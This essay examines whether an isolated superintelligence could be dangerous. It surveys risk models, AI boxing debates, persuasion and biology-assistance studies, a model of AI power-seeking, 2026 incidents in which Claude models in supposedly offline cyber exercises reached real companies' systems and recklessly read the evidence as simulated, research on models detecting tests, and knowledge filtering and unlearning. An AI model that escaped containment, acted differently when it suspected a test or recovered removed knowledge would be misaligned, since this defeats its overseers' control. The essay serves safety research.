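In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that a superintelligence with no outgoing connections is no threat. He compares it to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely unable to move or speak. He distinguishes the central system, which makes decisions, from peripheral systems, which carry them out. He counts nuclear weapons as peripheral systems, and also words, since Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense* helped start the American Revolution.

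On this view, the danger always comes from the peripheral systems. An asteroid can destroy a civilisation with no intelligence behind it. Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus and used it to kill about a million people in two years. Sotos says the same brain couldn't have done this in Switzerland.

If words count as outputs, the claim that an isolated mind can't do harm is true almost by definition. The example of Stalin gives less support to the idea that the central system hardly matters. Stalin didn't start out in charge of the security apparatus, but won control of it by outmanoeuvring his rivals, largely through meetings and appointments. A mind that begins with little more than words can therefore sometimes acquire much more powerful peripheral systems.

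### How much risk would one more mind add?

Sotos then asks how much danger a superintelligence would add if it did have connections. He treats it as one more member of a group that can already end civilisation. If the group has N members who act independently, and each has a probability P of ending civilisation in any year, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this to one half gives civilisation's median remaining lifetime,

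T = ln 0.5 / (N ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.693 / (NP)

In his main example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to bring civilisation down, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. The median lifetime is then 231 years. A superintelligence with the same P becomes member 3,001 and shortens the median by about

0.693 / (N(N + 1)P)

which is 28 days. If there were already 30,000 such biologists, the median would be 23 years and the newcomer would shorten it by less than seven hours.

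One objection is that a superintelligence might be far more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos replies that an AI 100 times as likely to end civilisation would count as only 100 biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". Under his formula, it would shorten the median lifetime of a civilisation by about seven and a half years. He also considers an AI with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which would count as 50,000 biologists. He doesn't give the resulting lifetime, but under his formula the median would fall from 231 years to about 13.

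Sotos argues that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a more likely and more immediate prospect than a murderous superintelligence. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people published at least five papers on genetic techniques. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years. If they had all had this ability since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival so far is some evidence that fewer people have the ability or that they are less likely to use it. Either would leave more room for an AI to raise the risk.

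The calculation also makes AI look unimportant partly because it assumes that the human danger is already enormous. If governments cut the number of dangerous biologists from 3,000 to 30, the median without AI would rise from 231 years to about 23,000. With the 5-per-cent AI, it would rise only from 13 years to about 14. Sotos could fairly reply that his main practical recommendation, securing weapons and laboratories against people, would also make the AI less dangerous. How much less would depend on whether the AI could find ways round the safeguards that people couldn't.

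Counting the AI as one independent member of the group is also doubtful, because it could increase N by running as many copies or by helping people who would otherwise fail. Sotos expects specialised software to start helping people in this way well before any superintelligence exists. For a completely isolated mind, though, P is zero, so its danger depends on how long it stays isolated.

### An answer is an output

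*Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, a LessWrong discussion, considers an AI with no ordinary means of output. One participant imagined sealing the machine in a lead box at the bottom of the ocean. This would presumably contain it, but then "you might as well skip the step of actually making the AI". A later comment said the really difficult problem was containing a strong AI while getting anything useful out of it.

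One participant suggested freezing the machine occasionally to inspect its thoughts. Another replied that whoever looked could find a message there. Others doubted this because the AI wouldn't know anyone would look and would have to write the message without a clear model of human minds. Those are good reasons to expect an ignorant mind to fail, but they don't apply to one that has read everything people have written about AI and psychology. Any physical computer also affects its surroundings in ways its builders don't intend, and the participants disagreed about whether an AI could ever use these effects.

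A programmer in the discussion pointed out that isolation would also have to start early. Programs never work the first time, so the developers would spend a long time testing a half-finished AI, which they couldn't do without interacting with it. If they sealed the box only on the day they finished, they would have to explain why the AI had been safe the day before, when it had only a couple of small bugs left. The programmer also thought that building special hardware for a secure box could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and leave a project far behind less cautious competitors.

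A person who reads the machine's answers can take actions that the machine can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model that produces only text may still have substantial influence if people or software act on that text. One yes-or-no answer lets the machine choose between two things its users are willing to do. Ten such answers let it choose among 1,024 combinations, and a design for a new chemical plant might let it bring about something that none of its users had thought of.

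The readers' ability to check the machine's output matters more than how much of it they read. If the machine factors a large number, anyone can multiply the factors to check the answer. Hall draws a similar contrast in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* between a mathematical proof, which people can check against formal rules, and a prediction about what a protein does, which somebody has to test in a living system. Isolating the machine sacrifices less of its usefulness when its answers are easy to check, because people can use them without trusting the machine.

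There is also constant pressure to remove the person who reads the system's answers. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, argues that a system that only answers questions is less of a problem than one that acts, but that people could fairly easily convert the first into the second. Someone can write a short program that asks the system what to do next, carries out the answer and reports the result. This saves the user from doing each step by hand, so people have a reason to do it even when nobody wants the system to have more power.

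### Capability and power

A machine that can communicate may still be unable to do much. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish an AI's capability from its power. They argue that humans are powerful because of their tools rather than their raw intelligence, and that critics who worry about superintelligence conflate capability with power. Their proposals therefore focus on limiting what AI systems can do in practice, through measures such as monitoring and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what it needs for its task. Kapoor also said in a podcast interview with the Carnegie Endowment that even capable systems cannot have power in the real world without human and institutional choices.

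How much harm a general AI could do depends on its surroundings. *Set Sail For Fail?* imagines sending a small data centre containing one back in time to the Amazon jungle, where it could do nothing of interest. It could do little more in seventeenth-century London. Today, however, it could rent computers from companies that know little about their customers and pass for a human colleague in mostly online relationships. Even assuming that the AI makes no revolutionary discoveries and manipulates people no better than the best human con artist, the essay describes plausible ways for an AI with a harmful goal to be dangerous.

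Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power requires choices by other people, but an AI's capability affects those choices. A company is more likely to give an AI access to its accounts if the AI is good at accounting. Their view also offers limited reassurance about the brain in a box because it may not cover such a system. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, notes that they exclude "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent in its usual form, from their account of how people and AI will divide up work.

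Some shortages would delay even an AI that people trusted completely. Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent in minutes and immediately finds a perfect plan, but needs billions of copies of some physical object that nobody has made yet. Factories would take time to produce them, and people might notice the plan and stop it in the meantime.

### Skilled advice and unskilled hands

A mind that can only talk needs someone else to do its physical work, and that person may find it difficult to turn good advice into results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience and spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory without teachers. Half could use the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the Internet, and the others had only the Internet.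 In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 per cent. Both groups of participants rated YouTube more helpful than any of the language models, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

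But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Models have improved a lot since then, and a skilled technician would have made better use of the same advice. The trial is good evidence that an AI's score on a written biology test can exaggerate how much it helps a beginner, but weak evidence about what a much more capable mind could do by advising experienced people.

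### Ideas waiting for experiments

Professional scientists have the skills that those beginners lacked, but they still have to wait for experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 of them. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data.

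The survey relies on people's impressions, and Hall notes that recruiting scientists through online panels may have attracted frequent users of AI. Still, the result is what one would expect if thinking became easier but experiments stayed as hard as before. Automation has not yet made experiments easy. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

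Extra thought can be useful even as the backlog of untested ideas grows, because someone has to decide which ones to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that this choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, how much the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Suppose that one of 100 compounds works and a laboratory can test five a month. Testing them in random order would take about ten months on average. If a mind could correctly narrow the list to ten, the laboratory would find the right one within two months. The mind would still need experiments, but far fewer of them.

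Scientists who use AI seem to expect something like this. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covered scientists on an OpenAI plan for academic researchers, who are presumably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

### Persuading people to help

An AI without money or a body could try to persuade people to fund it or act for it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) have since compared AI with skilled human persuaders.

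In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had a typed conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to an AI and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

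This experiment doesn't clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity voluntarily. The researchers also chose the charity, told the AI what strategy to use and gave people the money to donate. Getting a stranger to hand over savings or break a law would be much harder.

The amounts are small too. An AI that raised 21.3 pence per conversation would need about 470,000 conversations to raise £100,000. If each conversation took ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the AI could finish in about eight hours, but only if they could find 470,000 people who were willing to talk and had each been given a pound.

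In another of the experiments, AI changed people's views on political issues more than elite debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. The AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage disappeared. The restricted AI knew just as much as before, so in this case a narrower output channel reduced its influence to roughly that of a very good human debater.

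A skilled system can also attract resources without trying to persuade anyone. Companies build data centres for capable models because customers will pay to use those models. The models don't own the equipment, but they run on it, and a model that works well gives its owners a reason to buy more.

### Starting from nothing

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models how an AI with no power could gain it step by step. Gans, an economist, imagines a world in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. People have strengths between 0 and 1, and f(s) is the amount owned by people of strength s. The AI wants only to make paperclips, and it begins with a strength of 0 and no resources. Reaching strength y costs c(y) and allows it to take what everyone weaker than y owns. That leaves it with

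∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

to turn into paperclips. If every increase in strength brings in more than it costs, the AI does best by continuing until it can take everything.

However, the AI can only use resources it took in earlier steps, so its first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually assume the AI would begin by persuading people or trading with them.

A simple example suggests how much depends on that first step. Suppose that people own one unit of resources in total, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1, and that reaching strength y uses up y²/2 units. The AI can climb gradually to the top, where it takes the whole unit and has half a unit left. Now suppose that getting started uses up another 0.01 units. The AI would still have 0.49 units left at the top, but it can't begin because it has no resources. If somebody gave it slightly more than 0.01 units, it could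 go all the way. In this model, the AI's lack of resources protects people completely until someone gives it a little help, after which they have almost no protection.

Real people would have more defences than the model allows, because Gans assumes they can't form coalitions. They could also notice the early steps and refuse to cooperate with later ones.

Gans also argues that the AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that it can improve itself only by creating specialised AIs, and that it can gain power only through a helper AI that specialises in gaining power. The helper would be stronger than its creator and would want power for its own sake, so it would keep everything it took. The paperclip AI would have the same trouble controlling its helper that people have controlling AI, and if it foresaw this, it would leave the helper switched off. The argument fails if the AI can improve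 itself directly or make helpers that share its goal. The argument also assumes that the AI understands its situation well, and an ignorant one might switch on the helper by mistake.

### Which deprivation protects most?

Blocking all output gives the strongest protection but is the hardest to maintain, because a machine without output is useless to the people who paid for it. They have a reason to allow output as soon as the machine works. Isolation can also fail by accident, as it did in several companies' tests in 2026. A narrow channel is easier to maintain because the machine can do useful work while people limit how much it sends and check what they receive.

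A lack of resources gives weaker protection, which depends on what other people decide. It delays anything that requires factories or experiments, which gives people time to notice what is happening. But owners will keep lending a machine equipment and access if it makes good use of them, and each loan may seem too small to matter.

A machine with harmful goals could do much less with outputs and resources if it lacked knowledge of the world, but the same lack of knowledge would make it less useful to its owners. For example, it couldn't give good medical advice without information about the human body.

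How long any of these limits lasts depends partly on the machine's job. A machine that only proves theorems needs to know very little about the world, and a simple program can check its proofs before anyone reads them. A machine that designs medicines has to know a lot about human bodies, and people can find out whether its designs work only by making and testing them.

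## How closely do today's AI systems match the thought experiment?

Today's leading AI systems have everything that the brain in a box lacks. They start with an enormous amount of knowledge, take in text and images, act through computers, and run on equipment that other people pay for. The closest real experiments remove a model's knowledge of one subject while leaving its extensive knowledge of others, and even that is hard to do permanently.

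### Knowledge before the first task

Leading developers rarely say how much data they train on. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Anthropic's June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's size and training data among the details the company did not disclose. Some developers of open models disclose more. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token is about three quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 200,000 years to read that much text.

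A model absorbs all this in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token, before anybody gives it a task. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that pretraining gives models abilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that later training brings them out in a usable form. They mention that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents.

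Language models retain only part of the information in their training data. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. On that estimate, a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could hold about 2 × 10^9 bits. This is twice what Turing thought a program needed to pass for a person in conversation.

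### What text teaches about sight

Many leading systems accept images, so they no longer lack senses as the system in the thought experiment does. Text-only models are a better test of how much a system can learn about the visible world from words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reviews several studies of this. In one, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' internal representations of colour words with a colour space in which distances match how different the colours look to people. The two arrangements partly agreed, although the models had never seen a colour. In another, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 what "left" meant in a small grid drawn with text characters. The model could often work out related words such as "right", but smaller models struggled.

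Models also learn about places from text. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activity inside Llama 2 when it read the city's name. The model had not been given a map, so it had evidently combined some of the information in its training text, where people write about neighbouring places together, mention borders and journeys, and quote coordinates.

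However, a model may represent something without being able to use it. *A failure of Imagination* cites a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, who gave language models a list of steps through an unseen network of places. The models built an internal map of the network but largely failed to use it.

Models' knowledge of how things look is also patchy. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models' representations of words captured sensory contrasts. Most scored between 50 and 70 per cent, and BERT, an old text-only model, scored highest at 72 per cent. Models also trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts. Most models did worse on words about sight than on words about the other senses. The study compares this with people born blind, who learn much about shape, texture and size from descriptions but have more trouble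 with colour. That comparison is too generous to the models, because blind people can also touch and hear.

Giving a model more descriptions of visible things doesn't always help. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) tested five models with a question about colour constancy, the way an object seems to keep its colour when the light changes. A model with 25 per cent visual descriptions in the relevant part of its training text answered correctly, while those with more got it wrong. This is a single question, but it is a reason not to treat quantity of text as a measure of understanding.

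These results support Yudkowsky's view that a machine could learn a lot from the Internet without a body. They give little support to the idea that a mind could do the same from a few raw signals, because people who could see had already identified the objects, named the colours and drawn the maps.

### Tools and money

Current AI systems usually act through a computer. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can fill in online forms and update a company's customer records. Agents like this often work for hours without a person stepping in.

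Today's AI systems have whatever resources their users give them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 costs $50 for each million tokens it produces, so $1,000 would buy 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words, not counting the cost of the tokens it reads. An agent can also have a budget to spend on other things. In 2025 Anthropic let a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts.

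In both examples, the system owns nothing, and the user can take back the money or the access. Physical work still depends on people, who may fail to turn good advice into results, as most of the novices in the biology trial did.

### Boxes that turned out to be open

The thought experiment assumes a closed box, but in 2026 several real test environments that were meant to be closed turned out to have Internet access. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The developers had told the models that they were in a simulation without Internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

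The models misread their situation in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the Internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire Internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points.

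Claude Mythos 5 is the case that worries Anthropic most. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Fresh copies of the model, shown each piece of that evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model became more willing to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

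Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases as closer to operational failures. By September the company thought the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. This matters for the thought experiment because it suggests that a model's statements about where it is may be a poor guide to the evidence it has. The models did stick to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

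People can also end a machine's isolation on purpose, or the machine can break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the three incidents the company had reported by then from one at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 Internet access. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

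A box can fail without its developer noticing for months. One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. With enough boxes, at least one will probably fail, even if each is very reliable. If each of 141,000 tests had a one in 100,000 chance of an unnoticed connection, independent of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 76 per cent. Real failures may come in clusters, since the same outside partner had built all four of Anthropic's exercises.

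Wrongly believing that a box is closed can also make it more dangerous. The testers had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such exercises, and the models had reason to think their actions would hurt nobody. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so they are a reason not to rely on the box alone rather than a reason to stop using one. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", explaining that the incidents had left it less certain. OpenAI adopted stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra, along with monitoring of everything the model does and writes while reasoning.

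### How well do models know their situation?

Models are better at recognizing tests when asked directly. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

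Part of this may come from recognising a writing style. In one comparison, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues correct for this. Their test measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, not how often it raises the question unprompted.

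Models' unprompted remarks about being tested are difficult to interpret. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples in trials by the evaluation company Apollo Research, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests or might only show its awareness less. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that this awareness is probably a collection of partly related abilities rather than a single property. The Mythos 5 incident fits that description, since the model judged the evidence differently depending on whether it was in the middle of a task.

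It is also unclear how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another that found at most small effects on open models' answers. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

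Today's models have read exams, computer logs and a great deal about how people test AI, so they can recognise a test largely by matching what they see to what they know. A brain in a box couldn't do this because it has no such knowledge.

### Making a capable model ignorant

Nobody has built a capable mind without knowledge, though some companies are trying to train agents without human data. Several groups have instead built models that lack knowledge of one subject. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They wanted to make openly released models safer, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

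The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. Fewer than 10 per cent of documents were flagged. In the weaker version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The stronger version removed every flagged document. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

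O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their general knowledge seemed unaffected.

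The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The researchers note that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker may find it harder to collect good material than to get computing power.

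But a filtered model could still use the information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. The models hadn't learned the facts in training, but they could still read and apply them, so a single paragraph could make up for the missing knowledge on a given question. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, made the supplied text harder to use. No defence the researchers tried worked against retraining and supplied text together.

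This is the closest thing to a direct test of what happens when a model that lacks knowledge gets an input channel. It shows that ignorance gives little protection once the model has the right text, though the model would still have to find that text or have somebody find it. The test used fairly weak models and questions with short answers, so it doesn't show that a filtered model could carry out a long project from a library of papers.

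### Better filters and modest practice

Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless page may contain one revealing sentence. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

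Companies' own filters are often less ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the training data, and leaves filters aimed at particular harms to future work.

### Why removed knowledge comes back

Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, would be much more convenient, since the developer could keep an existing model. Retraining without the unwanted data would be the surest method, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says an exact equivalent is computationally infeasible for large models. Developers therefore use approximations, which may keep the knowledge out of a model's output but leave traces of it in the parameters.

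*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that current methods of erasing knowledge from a model mostly alter the dominant patterns in its internal activity, which retraining easily restores. Changes to minor patterns lasted longer. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) used small networks whose stored rules researchers could inspect. With some methods, an erased rule came back even when the retraining data didn't contain it, apparently because enough of the underlying structure remained.

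In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to suppress medical knowledge while the model was still forming. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step adjusted the network to predict medical text worse. They then counted how much text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, would make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The results for models with about a billion parameters were:

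| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with removing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Removing individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Removing documents and suppressing during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The improvement is large, but the model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, and retraining on about a 10,000th of that amount undid even the strongest method. These figures also look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood 300 million tokens of retraining. The difference is probably due in part to the tests. A model can improve its predictions by learning the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer precise questions.

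Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, raise a more basic doubt about whether filtering out knowledge makes a model resist retraining. They retrained two of the *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered model reached 58.5 per cent on the questions it practised, against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered one. They then rescaled some of the filtered model's parameters, in effect doubling one number and halving another that multiplies it. This left every answer the same but changed how the model responded to training, and it now reached 69.3 per cent when retrained.

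Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was an artefact of how the parameters were scaled, which seems too strong. On questions that neither model had practised, the rescaled filtered model still scored 54 per cent to the unfiltered model's 60, though with only three runs of each the gap is uncertain. Their experiment also lasted only 293 steps. But they are right that how much a system knows doesn't determine how fast it can learn, and they prove it with a simple model that contains no information about the right answers and learns them in one step.

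Another approach is to concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of the network during training and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this with biology knowledge in a model trained on Wikipedia. The removal was hard to reverse by retraining, but the model had only 254 million parameters.

### Working out what somebody left out

A filter may remove every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can put such clues together. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements that gave the distance between an unnamed "City 50337" and other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked what City 50337 was, the model could often answer that it was Paris, and say what country it was in and what people ate there.

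The geometry isn't hard. One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually determines which point is right. Treutlein and colleagues were surprised that the model did this without writing down any reasoning and without seeing the statements together. In other experiments, models trained on single coin flips could determine whether a coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of a function could often define it.

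The method was unreliable. Models failed to learn some functions and estimated distances poorly for cities near the hidden one. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks that both attempted. Earlier training had already taught the model where Paris is and what Parisians eat. Identifying one of 1,000 well-known cities takes only about 10 bits of information, and everything else in the model's answers came from that training. A mind that had never heard of France could have worked out City 50337's position relative to the other cities, but not its name.

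Later studies have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain new data. In an experiment described in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Nobody had mentioned the date, but the old names fitted that period, and the model seems to have adopted other features of it.

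Such inferences complicate attempts to remove knowledge. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with versions retrained from scratch without a particular Wikipedia article. The retrained models still knew some facts that only that article had stated, presumably by inferring them from similar articles. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for chains of remaining facts that would let a model reconstruct a deleted one. For example, a model that has forgotten that two characters in a novel are sisters can still work it out if it remembers who their parents are.

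So far, filtering has worked despite the clues it leaves in the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* models scored at chance on the harder questions, even though they had read plenty of ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, whereas Treutlein and colleagues found that a stronger model was better at inferring what was missing. Both trends could hold up to some model size, beyond which better inference might start to make filtering less effective. The largest filtered model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, which is too small to show whether that happens.

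### Small models that look things up

Some researchers want models to know less for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that trades encyclopaedic knowledge for ability. It might not know when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look up the date. Such a model could run on a phone or laptop.

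Microsoft had already moved in this direction with Phi-3-mini, a 2024 model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its developers removed facts such as the results of particular football matches from the training data to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning. For its size, the model did well on reasoning tests, but it did poorly on trivia, and the developers suggested connecting it to a search engine.

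Such a model would need to look up names, dates, prices, measurements, laws and recent events, but it couldn't look up everything it needed to know. To use a library, it would already have to understand the language of the books, know roughly what kinds of things exist, recognise which facts it was missing and judge which sources to trust. A mind without that knowledge would be like the boxed mind that doesn't know which 20 questions to ask. At 2 bits per parameter, a core with a billion parameters could hold about 250 megabytes of facts, so it would resemble an educated person with a poor memory much more than a brain in a box.

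Moving facts out of the model would make its knowledge easier to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive information in a separate database and let the model access it only for trusted users. This works while the company runs the model on its own computers, but anyone with their own copy could connect it to a different database.
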